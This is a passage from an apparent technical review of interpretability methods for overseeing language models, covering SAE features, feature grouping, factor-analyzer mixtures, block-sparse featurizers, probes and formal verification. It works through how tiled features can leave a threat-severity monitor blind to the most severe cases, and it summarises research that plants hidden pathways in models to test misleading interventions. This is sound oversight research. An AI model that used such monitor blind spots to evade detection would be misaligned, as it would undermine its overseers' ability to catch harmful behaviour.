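The numbers hᵢ account for how often each feature is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if, given the state of all the other features, i and j tend to be active together, and negative if they exclude each other. A standard algorithm then groups strongly coupled features, whether the coupling is positive or negative. This search found the scale of scientific uncertainty.

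In a test on colours, days and temperatures, the couplings clearly separated the three concepts, as did a simpler measure of joint activity, but the similarity of the directions did not. However, the test used only three features per concept. Groups are harder to find in real SAEs because dilution mixes positive and negative couplings. Bhalla and colleagues themselves describe grouping as a workaround.

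Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, measured how much grouping helps on artificial activations with 128 known concepts, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes. They scored how well each method recovered a concept's part of the activation, with 1 as a perfect score. Single SAE features averaged 0.36. When concepts occurred independently, two grouping methods raised this to 0.60 and 0.65. When some concepts tended to occur together, their scores fell to 0.41 and 0.59, probably because they merged features from different concepts. The method that scored 0.59 also corrects for the influence of other features, as the Ising model does.

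### An alarm on a severity scale

An invented example shows how tiling can defeat a monitor. Suppose a model represents the severity of threats along a curve, from 0 for an idle grumble to 10 for a detailed plan to kill. An SAE tiles the curve with five features centred on 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. For a text of severity s, the feature centred on c has the strength

max(0, 1 − |s − c|/2)

An overseer finds the feature centred on 7 and sees threatening messages among the examples that activate it most strongly. The overseer labels the feature "serious threats" and sets an alarm for whenever its activation reaches 0.5.

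| Severity | Feature 5 | Feature 7 | Feature 9 | Alarm on feature 7 | Features 7 + 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | Silent | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Sounds | 1 |
| 8.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Silent | 1 |
| 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | Silent | 0.75 |

The alarm sounds only for severities from 6 to 8. If all severities from 6 to 10 were equally common, it would miss half of them, including the worst. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch the case at 8.5, but it would also flag the one at 5.5 and still miss the one at 9.5. Testing might not reveal the gap. If the overseer finds test cases by searching for texts that activate feature 7, they will all come from the range that the feature covers.

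Reading the group repairs the alarm. With the same threshold of 0.5, the sum of features 7 and 9 sounds it all the way from 6 to 10. The group also gives an estimate of the severity, which is the average of the centres weighted by strength. For the case at 8.5, this is

(0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 9) / (0.25 + 0.75) = 8.5

Binary features would give a coarser estimate of 8, because the features for 7 and 9 would both be on and count equally. With graded features, the estimate stays at 8.5 even if the concept is present at only half strength, so the overseer can tell a faint sign of a severe threat from a clear sign of a mild one.

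The average can mislead when used alone. A message with a grumble at severity 1 and a threat at severity 9 would average 5, although the sum of the top two features would still set off the alarm. The repair also depends on grouping the right features. If the group leaves out feature 9, the alarm is no better than before, and if it includes a feature for severe weather, the alarm will sound for storms. Some real features, such as the final-digit features for years, don't have a single centre as these five do, so an overseer would have to fit the estimate to labelled examples.

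### Regions with positions inside them

Some tools report a region of activation space and a position within it from the start. One is the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), an established statistical method that Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied to language models. It assumes that an activation in region k has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are a few directions along which the region varies most, z is the position along those directions, and ε is noise. Both z and ε follow Gaussian distributions, so the probability density over all the regions is

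p(x) = Σ πₖ N(x; μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)

The weight πₖ is the share of activations that belong to region k, N is a Gaussian density with the given centre and spread, and Ψ describes the noise. To read an activation, the tool calculates how likely each region is to have produced it, and then where it lies within the likely ones. This gives a discrete choice of region and a continuous position within it. The regions depend only on where activations fall, unlike attracting basins, which depend on how later layers respond.

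Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on 100 million activations. The mixtures had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions in each region. One narrow region in Llama covered uses of the word "National", and its directions separated historic registers, sports leagues and government committees. A broader region covered genres of film and fiction.

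They then tested whether the method could isolate a single variable, such as a place's continent, well enough that changing it in the activation changed the model's answers. A supervised procedure chose which parts of the SAE and the MFA to use. The last two columns of the table show methods that also learn from labels but work on the activations directly. Masking selects individual numbers in the activation, while distributed alignment search (DAS) learns its own directions.

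| Model and variable | SAE | MFA | Masking | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7% | 85.7% | 69.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemma, language | 58.9% | 64.0% | 58.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma, country | 56.1% | 60.0% | 65.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma, answer position | 64.9% | 80.2% | 82.1% | 92.0% |
| Llama, continent | 70.6% | 81.6% | 78.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama, language | 56.8% | 67.3% | 63.1% | 69.1% |
| Llama, country | 57.6% | 62.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
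| Llama, answer position | 65.6% | 70.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |

The MFA beat the SAE on all eight tasks and came close to DAS on several, but did much worse than DAS on answer position (which option in a multiple-choice question is correct). Shafran and colleagues also ran the Gemma tasks using only the centres of the regions. Accuracy barely changed for the three geographical variables but fell from 80% to 39% for answer position. The region was enough to identify a continent, but identifying the answer position also required the location within the region.

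In steering, moving activations towards a region's centre usually worked better than adding an SAE direction, but prompting the model worked better still. Shafran and colleagues also report that 96% of an MFA's description of an activation was interpretable, measured by the length of its parts, compared with 29% for SAEs. The two figures aren't fully comparable. An MFA description had only two parts, and annotators judged the second by whether nearby activations shared a theme, whereas an SAE description had many parts, each of which had to match an existing label.

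An MFA can also split a scale across several regions. In a sample from the mixtures with 8,000 regions, 61% of regions shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% shared it with all three. An overseer who watched only one region could therefore miss severe cases in a neighbouring one, as with SAE features. Finding the right regions also takes labelled examples. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for concepts with many values, picks a region by comparing how strongly each region responds to texts with and without the concept.

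A more basic limitation is that a mixture treats each activation as coming from one region, while most activations carry several concepts at once. If severity had ten stretches and a text could have any of ten topics, a mixture might need 100 regions to cover the combinations, while a sum of features would need only 20. Bhalla and colleagues found that an MFA explained about 55% of the variance in Llama's activations, well below the 85% they required of the SAEs in their main experiments.

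### Blocks of directions

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, keep the sum but replace each single direction with a block of several. Their block-sparse featurizers rebuild an activation as

x̂ = Σ z_g D_g, summed over the active blocks g

Each D_g is a set of b directions, and z_g is a list of b coordinates, which can be negative. In two of the three versions, the tool keeps the k blocks whose coordinates have the largest norm and sets the rest to zero. With b = 1, each block is a single direction, as in an SAE.

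In the earlier example, the activation for "She left on Tuesday" was (1.87, 2.35, 0.5), with weekdays in a plane and the past tense on a third axis. A weekday block would read the first two coordinates, (1.87, 2.35), as a vector. Its length gives the strength of the weekday concept, and its angle gives the day. An ordinary SAE couldn't cover all seven days with two perpendicular directions, because its strengths are never negative, so the two directions together would reach only a quarter of the plane.

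On artificial data made by summing known shapes, single blocks recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of each concept's contribution, compared with 53% for an SAE and 38% for an MFA. The data had exactly the structure that blocks assume, so this shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that they hold in a real network.

For DINOv3, a vision model with no known list of concepts, Fel and colleagues compared how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. Much of the saving comes from specifying whole blocks of directions instead of individual directions. Specifying which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 78 bits, while specifying 30 of 3,000 directions takes about 239. Descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions. Even blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision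 Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun find this unsurprising because images are views of three-dimensional scenes.

Blocks also captured a whole scale that earlier tools had split into pieces. InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has well-known neurons that each respond to curved lines within a narrow range of angles. SAE features had covered most of the angles between those ranges, but each feature also covered only a narrow range. A single block was active at every angle and arranged the angles in a loop.

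In another test, Fel and colleagues rendered 12 three-dimensional models under a moving sun and looked for blocks that followed the light. The length of one block's coordinates tracked the amount of sunlight on the object. Length gave the concept's value here, although it is supposed to show whether a concept is present, so an overseer still has to check what length means for each block.

Most of this research comes from Goodfire, but Jerpelea and Ananthram, who work at Columbia University, confirmed the main advantage and found limits. In their artificial data, blocks scored 0.77 whether or not concepts tended to occur together. But some shapes were still split between two blocks, and some blocks merged up to three straight-line concepts. Limiting how often overlapping blocks could be active together raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. In real vision models, most concepts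 were split among several blocks, and the researchers had to remove quite a few at once to see an effect.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) extends blocks to models that control robots. However, Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks are a poor match for language. The evidence above comes from images and artificial data, so it doesn't yet support using blocks to monitor a language model.

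### Finding concepts nobody has named

The best argument for keeping separate features is that an overseer may not know what to look for. *Position* points out that most negative results for SAEs come from tasks where the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. An auditor trying to find out what is biasing a model doesn't know this in advance, and an SAE can suggest candidates without labelled examples.

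Research on curves has usually started from a known variable, such as the character count. Fel and colleagues likewise found the lighting block by comparing blocks with the known position of the sun. MFAs and block-sparse featurizers train without labels, so they might reveal unknown concepts, but naming what they find takes more work. Someone can interpret a single direction by reading the texts on which it is strongest, but for a block they also have to work out what changes from one part of it to another.

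Tiled features can still be a useful starting point. An overseer who finds a "serious threats" feature learns that the model represents something like threat severity, and can then look for the rest of the scale.

*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) tested an alternative to SAEs for discovering concepts. It gave a language-model agent search tools and asked it to list the main concepts in a passage from the model's activations. On two collections of text, the agent's lists covered more of the important concepts than lists from existing SAEs, whose labels were often vague. The test averaged activations over each passage, which favoured concepts present throughout. It is therefore weaker evidence about finding a rare concept that appears in one sentence, which may be the kind an overseer most needs to find.

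### How simple probes compare

When the overseer does know the concept, a probe is usually a better choice than an SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks, mostly on Gemma-2-9B. They compared probes on SAE features with five standard methods that used the activations directly. Some tests had scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. Adding SAE probes to the standard methods did not consistently improve results in any of these conditions.

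How well SAE probes perform against ordinary probes depends on how the comparison is set up. When all the methods read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks. When SAE probes could use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6%, but this fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that positive and negative results for SAEs needn't contradict each other, because studies differ in how they combine tokens, select features and choose baselines.

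Kantamneni and colleagues also show that a feature can be narrower than its label. A feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the text was translated into French. In one case, though, a single feature did better than a probe. Many sentences in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were mislabeled, and on those a feature for ungrammatical text was more accurate than a probe trained on the faulty labels.

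Probes also did better in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial data with known features. They averaged an F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) Most of these comparisons test for a concept's presence, not its degree. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) includes a graded quantity, the error in the model's estimate of an angle. A linear probe predicted it with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single SAE feature passed the researchers' tests for it. We would expect this if the information were spread over many features.

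Probes also need little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that the monitored model has already computed the activations, whereas using a second language model of similar ability as the monitor could double the compute. But the paper's probes failed to generalise from short texts to long ones.

A probe needs labelled examples, and there may be very few for the most worrying behaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers with as few as one positive example. With one to ten positives, using hundreds or thousands of negatives instead of an equal number raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average. However, spam is an easy concept for a language model, and half of the test examples were positive. If only one message in 10,000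 were a real case, a probe that wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 100 false alarms for every real case.

A probe for a graded concept can misread parts of the scale that its examples don't cover. Suppose severity follows three-quarters of a circle, with mild threats at (1, 0), moderate ones at (0, 1) and the most severe at (0, −1). A probe that uses the difference between moderate and mild, (−1, 1), gives moderate threats a reading of 1 and mild ones −1. The most severe threats also get −1, so the probe can't distinguish them from mild ones. To avoid this, the overseer needs examples from the whole scale, and neighbouring SAE features could help find texts from the missing parts.

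## Verifying what a concept stands for and what it does

Suppose an overseer reads a threat severity of 8 out of 10 from a model's activations. Acting on that number means accepting three claims: the feature stands for threats rather than angry language in general, the severity is close to 8, and the model uses the feature to produce its output. Evidence for one claim may not support the others. For example, a probe can accurately read a value that the model does not use.

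### When a feature matches a human concept

Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set: all the activations for which a person would say that the concept is present. They compare it with the region of activation space where every feature in a chosen group of SAE features is active. They define three criteria, each stricter than the last:

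- Detection: the group is active on every example of the concept. A group that is active on everything would pass.
- Separation: the group is also inactive on all the other examples the researchers have observed.
- Approximation: the group's region fits the concept tightly, so it also excludes activations unlike any observed so far.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 texts contain threats, and a group of features is active on 90 of them and on 30 harmless texts. The group's missing error is 1% (10 missed threats out of 1,000 texts), and its contamination error is 3% (30 harmless texts out of 1,000). Its F1 score is 0.82.

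The shape of a concept limits how well features can match it. In an ordinary SAE, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. If temperatures lie along a straight line, no single feature can pick out "mild" (for example, 10 to 20 degrees), but two together can if one is active above 10 degrees and the other below 20. Zhang and colleagues prove that a group of features can approximate a concept as closely as we like only if the concept's region has no dents or holes. A ring of weekdays has a hole, so any group that covers the whole ring also covers its centre and would count an activation there as a weekday, even though it corresponds to no particular day.

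In a test on artificial two-dimensional data, no single feature could separate one of the concepts, and the best F1 score rose from 0.41 with one feature to 0.85 with four. A single feature separated another concept perfectly, but when the test included unfamiliar activations, even the best group of features scored only 0.93. An overseer who checks a monitor on a fixed set of texts is testing separation, but a monitor in use will also be run on texts unlike those in the test.

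A match can also fail in the opposite direction, because the group of features that best fits "threat" may fit "anger" even better. Zhang and colleagues found more of these disagreements when concepts overlapped. The overseer should therefore search for the features that best fit the concept, and then for the concept that best fits those features. For a graded concept, these criteria also need a cut-off, such as "severity of at least 7", so passing them wouldn't show that a reading of 8 is accurate.

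### Whether a finite list makes verification easier

Finite codes might be easier to verify than continuous activations, because if a layer can pass on only codes from a finite list, a claim about which code it is passing on is either exactly right or wrong. This argument assumes that an overseer can list all the states, that each code keeps its meaning, and that nothing passes outside the codes.

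The codes are easy to list, but they have too many combinations to review. There are 4,426,165,368 ways to choose 8 items from 64, so reviewing one combination per second would take 140 years. Zhang and colleagues couldn't try every group of features for the same reason. Reviewing the codes one at a time is enough only if each code has the same effect on later layers whatever the other codes are.

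A code is always the same vector, but it can stand for several things, as some codes did in the state-machine network. Sorting internal values into classes has a similar drawback. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) did this to check an explanation of a network that does modular addition. The classes removed variation that had no effect on later results, but they made it harder to validate what happened inside the network. A check on the classes can't distinguish two internal states that lead to the same result and fall into the same class.

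The assumption that all information passes through the codes holds only if every channel is quantized. In the football experiment, for instance, the MLP layers could still add any vector to the residual stream.

An overseer might instead use codes to record the activity of a model that doesn't use them itself. Liu (2026) tried this in *Probing the Latent World* on V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. Liu ran 48 short videos of five activities through the unmodified model, which produced 1,568 vectors for each video, one per small patch of the picture. Liu then fitted a codebook of eight codes to these vectors. Five of the codes stayed in use, and Liu labelled each video with the code most common among its patches.

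Most videos of each of the five activities had code 5. Nearly all the archery videos had it. The bowling videos were about 90% code 5 and 10% code 4, and the marching videos were about 70% code 5, 20% code 4 and 10% code 3. Liu compared three pairs of activities and reports a statistically significant difference for each, with mutual information of 0.036 bits for two pairs and 0.117 bits for the third. The shares of each code give 0.052 and 0.169 bits, so the published figures seem to be in nats. Telling two activities apart with certainty would take 1 bit, so the codes give little information about which activity a video shows.

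The evidence for even this small difference is weak. Each activity had at most ten videos, so 10% of the bowling videos is a single video. Liu acknowledges that the significance tests treated patches from the same video as independent, which makes the results look far more certain than they are. Liu also notes that the codebook may have divided a continuous range into separate codes. An earlier version of the analysis, which averaged the patches at each time step, found no significant difference between archery and bowling.

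Liu argues more broadly that codes let people audit a model's internal states with standard statistical tests. Codes make a convenient record because anyone can recount them. But V-JEPA 2 doesn't compute with these codes, and two vectors with the same code could lead to different predictions. An unchanged record therefore couldn't show that the model's internal states were unchanged.

### Claims with a tolerance

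A claim about a continuous value needs a tolerance, as in "the severity is between 7.5 and 8.5", and that tolerance has to come from measurement. Probes for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku were typically off by about 5, so a reading of 42 supports the claim that the count is roughly between 37 and 47.

To cover values that nobody has tested, the overseer also needs a bound on how fast the output can change:

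|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × |x − y|

The number L is called a Lipschitz constant. Suppose a monitor's alarm score changes by at most 0.2 for each point of severity, and the overseer tests it at each whole number from 0 to 10. Every severity in that range is within half a point of a tested one, so the overseer can use the eleven tests to estimate the score at any severity to within 0.1. If the score at severity 8 is 0.75 and the alarm sounds at 0.5 or above, the alarm must sound everywhere from 7.5 to 8.5.

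These tests can be inconclusive near a boundary. If the score at severity 6 is 0.55, the score at 5.5 could be as low as 0.45, so the tests can't show whether the alarm would sound there. Sharp jumps also require more tests, because L has to hold at the steepest point. In the two-neuron network from the discussion of stable regions, the output is flat except for inputs between 0.45 and 0.55, where it rises with a slope of 10. Guaranteeing its output to within 0.1 with L = 10 takes 50 evenly spaced tests between 0 and 1, although nine-tenths of that range is flat.

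The number of tests also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Testing every combination of eleven values in each of six dimensions takes about 1.8 million tests. If activations stay on a curve, the overseer can test only points along it, but the guarantee then covers only activations on the curve.

Codes still have boundaries between them. In the earlier codebook example, changing an activation from (0.9, 0.3) to (0.9, 0.4) switched the code. Later layers then receive an exact vector, but someone has to verify that texts near the boundary get the right code.

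Researchers have started to prove such claims about explanations of networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searches vision models for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. Its algorithms guarantee that a circuit agrees with the full model across a continuous region of inputs, not just on sampled images. They can also guarantee this agreement when the values that replace the rest of the network vary over a continuous range.

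### Proofs that use an explanation

A proof can also test whether an explanation of a network is good enough to predict its behaviour. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Their explanation was that the model attends much more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Attention grew by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increased by 1.

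They then wrote programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a model's weights. The simplest program runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. Others use parts of the explanation to skip most of this work and assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out:

| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
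| Also use the attention pattern to group inputs | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second method needs about 4 million times fewer operations than the first, and its guaranteed accuracy is less than 5 percentage points lower. It works because these models' structure ensures that if they are right on certain simpler inputs, they are also right on the more varied ones.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism on accuracy and simplicity. A better explanation should allow a tighter guarantee, a shorter proof, or both. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used such proofs to compare rival explanations of the same networks, and found that its own gave tighter guarantees from shorter proofs.

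Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, applied the approach to networks that add two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had described what entered and left the MLP layer, but to confirm what this layer did, they had to run it on every pair of inputs. Yip and colleagues found that each of the 512 neurons responds mainly to a wave of one frequency k, shifted by its own angle φ. For each frequency, the neurons' combined contribution to the score of a possible answer c is, apart from a factor that doesn't depend on c, close to an integral over all angles from −π to π:

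∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron acts as a thin rectangle under the curve. The neuron's angle sets where it samples the curve, and its weights set the rectangle's width.

This explanation makes it possible to bound the error without running the network. After separating out a simple linear part, Yip and colleagues show that the slope of the remaining curve is never more than 2. The area of a rectangle of width 0.1, centred on its sample point, therefore differs from the area under that curve by at most 0.005. Adding up these maximum errors takes one pass through the neurons, and the total bounds the error for all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

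In the main network, the guaranteed maximum error was 48 to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was only 3 to 5%. The guarantee is loose partly because it does not account for how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel, and it is too loose to prove by itself that the network gives the right answer. Of 151 trained networks, 100 had neurons whose input and output frequencies matched throughout. In those 100, the actual error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies, and the median guaranteed maximum error for those frequencies was 40%.

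The network has a finite number of neurons and inputs, but a continuous description made the proof shorter. This suggests that finite descriptions are not always easier to verify. A simple rule that covers many cases at once helps more than a list of cases, whether the rule is discrete or continuous.

These proofs cover tiny networks, and Gross and colleagues found an obstacle to extending them to larger ones. When they simplified several matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. If each layer could enlarge an error by 10%, a worst-case calculation over fifty layers would give a 117-fold increase, even if the errors mostly cancelled in practice.

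One alternative to proving what a network must do is to estimate what it usually does. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. Their method, developed at the Alignment Research Center, tracks the averages of the activations, how the activations vary together, and how far they depart from a Gaussian distribution. On random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of over 100. Its advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer. That would help an overseer worried about rare failures, but the method gives no guarantees, and these networks had random weights and Gaussian inputs, with much less structure than trained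 language models have.

### Causal tests that leave natural activations behind

Steering can test a claim about how a model uses a concept, but the result is evidence about the model's ordinary mechanism only if the changed activation causes the same later steps as a natural one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that an intervention can easily move an activation outside the region where natural activations lie. Suppose that region is a disc of radius 1 centred on zero, and a researcher combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1). Both original points are in the disc, but the result, (1, 1), is outside it, 1.41 from the centre.

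A straight line between two points on a curve leaves the curve. Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart on the weekday circle, so the midpoint of the line between them is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre. Gupta and colleagues found that activations nearer the centre were associated with less commitment to a single day. Moving an activation to that midpoint to represent Tuesday or Wednesday might therefore represent uncertainty instead.

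Grant and colleagues measured such departures for three common methods: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, and distributed alignment search (DAS). They stress that leaving the natural region can be harmless, for example if the difference doesn't affect later layers. It does harm when it activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The output may then change just as the researcher predicted, but for the wrong reason.

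Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect when an intervention changes a model's answer through the wrong mechanism. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway stayed inactive on every ordinary prompt in the test and became active only when an intervention pushed later activations beyond their usual values. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she". After each successful intervention, Liu and Chen switched off the planted pathways. If the answer changed back, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

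Distance from natural activations was a poor sign that an intervention was misleading. Two standard measures of this distance, taken at the site of the intervention, never had an AUROC above 0.62. On the pronoun task, their AUROCs were between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the sound ones.

Liu and Chen got better results with a check on later layers. They forced each later neuron back into the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This detected misleading successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Swapping codes could have the same problem,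 since each code may appear in ordinary use even if the combination never does.

It is less clear how often the problem arises in ordinary models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30%, but the researchers had deliberately kept DAS away from the directions that carried the real signal. This check would also have missed unusual combinations of activations in which each neuron stayed within its range.

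Manifold steering tries to avoid the problem by moving activations along the curve instead of across it. Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations for all questions with the same answer. They fitted one smooth curve through these averages and another through the average output probabilities. They then moved activations from one value to another in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the outputs strayed from the output curve. Lower scores are closer to the model's natural outputs, and they are comparable only within a row:

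| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, steering along the curve kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, these activations followed the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24.

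The agreement in both directions is good evidence that the curve matters for the output. It is weaker evidence about how the model reaches its answer, because few layers remain after layer 28 and the researchers scored only the output. An intervention can stay close to natural activations and still work through the wrong mechanism, as the planted pathways showed. A stronger test would also check the later neurons, as Liu and Chen did.

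The method also worked on a surface. The researchers gave the model long sequences of words that traced a random walk on a five-by-five grid, and the model learned the layout from the prompt. Moving an activation along one axis of the fitted surface changed the predicted position in that direction and barely changed it in the other.

In all these tests, the researchers knew the order of the values in advance, and the model's answers named the values directly. Wurgaft and colleagues leave refusal, sycophancy and persuasion to future work. For those concepts, researchers would have to find out which values exist and how they relate, then recognise their effects across whole passages.

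## Putting a model's concepts into human language

An overseer who has verified a reading usually has to explain it to other people, mostly in words. Here "discrete" refers to the description, because a language has a finite vocabulary. Colours, temperatures and the severity of threats vary continuously, so each word for them covers a range of values.

### How languages divide up colour

The World Color Survey recorded how speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies name 330 colour chips. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) used these data and data on American English to test whether languages divide colours efficiently.

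In their model, a speaker looks at a chip and has a meaning M in mind. Because perception is imprecise, M is a bell-shaped distribution over similar colours. The speaker says a word W, and the listener infers which colour Y the speaker may be thinking of. The best naming system minimises

I(M; W) − β I(W; Y)

The first term is complexity, the number of bits the word carries about the speaker's meaning. The second is accuracy, the number of bits it gives the listener about the colour, weighted by β. This trade-off, called the information bottleneck, is related to the one in rate-distortion theory. Complexity ranges from 0 bits for a language with one colour word to 8.4 bits for a language with a separate word for each of 330 equally common chips.

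The best naming system can be inconsistent. Suppose there are only three colours, blue, turquoise and green, all equally common, and two words, "blue" and "green". A speaker who sees blue assigns 75% probability to blue and 25% to turquoise. A speaker who sees green likewise assigns 75% to green and 25% to turquoise, and one who sees turquoise assigns 50% to turquoise and 25% to each of the others. If speakers always call turquoise "green", complexity is 0.92 bits and accuracy is 0.38 bits. If they call it "blue" half the time, complexity falls to 0.67 bits and accuracy to 0.30 bits. The inconsistent system is better when β, the weight on accuracy, is 3, but not when it is 5. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) argues more generally that soft categories and inconsistent naming may be efficient, and extends the theory beyond colour.

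Zaslavsky and colleagues found that all the languages came close to the theoretical limit. The average shortfall was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an earlier theory that measured complexity by the number of common colour terms. The languages also resembled the model's optimal systems, with an average dissimilarity of 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the earlier theory. The researchers fitted only β separately to each language, and they tested the model on languages they had left out when estimating how often people need to mention each colour. That estimate came from naming data, so the theory doesn't predict colour words from perception alone.

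As β rises, the optimal system gains categories through sudden splits, as in Rose's clustering method, even though the hues themselves don't change.

### Networks that develop their own words

Neural networks can develop colour-naming systems similar to those of human languages without learning any human language. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks to play a game. One network saw a colour and sent one of 1,024 words, and the other used the word to choose between that colour and a different one. Training rewarded only correct choices, but the resulting systems were near the theoretical limit of efficiency, and their complexity ranged from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, similar to that of human languages.

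The researchers then let the networks exchange partly continuous signals during training. The systems became more complex, and the most continuous signals also made them less efficient. This suggests that having to use separate words itself pushes networks towards simple categories. Simplicity also limited accuracy. In the games with the most similar colours, the best pair of networks was right 95.5% of the time with 2.50 bits, while a perfect score required a system with 5.39 bits.

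Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, developed a way to control this trade-off, the vector-quantized variational information bottleneck (VQ-VIB). It works in four steps:

1. The speaker network turns its input into the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution.
2. It draws a random point from that distribution.
3. It replaces the point with the nearest code in a codebook, and sends that code as its word.
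4. The listener network uses the code to rebuild the input and to carry out a task.

Take the codebook from the earlier example, with codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). If the mean is (0.9, 0.3), the speaker will often send (1, 0), the nearest code. But if the random point is (0.75, 0.45), it will send (0.7, 0.7) instead. The same colour can therefore get different words on different occasions, as in human languages. Training maximises

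λ_U × success − λ_I × rebuilding error − λ_C × complexity

where the three λs are weights. Complexity is hard to compute exactly, so training penalises an upper bound on it, the distance between each input's Gaussian and one fixed Gaussian. If every input produced the fixed Gaussian, the words would carry no information.

The best words for completing a task can differ from the best words for conveying information accurately. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, give the example of a passenger who has only two words to tell an inattentive driver about the angle of the steering wheel. Words meaning "straight" and "veering" are best if the only goal is to drive straight, but words like "left" and "right", which each cover half the circle, are best for conveying the angle. Like "straight" and "veering",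 labels such as "safe" and "unsafe" suit one decision but may provide little useful information for the next.

In the 2022 experiments, a speaker guided a listener to a landmark in a simple two-dimensional world, or described a colour to it. A higher λ_I helped the networks learn faster. Raising λ_C gradually made the vocabulary simpler and moved the colour systems through the range found in human languages. The codes also preserved the layout of the colours, with distances between codes accounting for 97% of the variation in distances between colours, against 76% for words with no built-in similarity to one another. A finite vocabulary can therefore preserve much of a continuous space if the listener receives the vectors, but a person who is told only "code 17" gets none of that layout.

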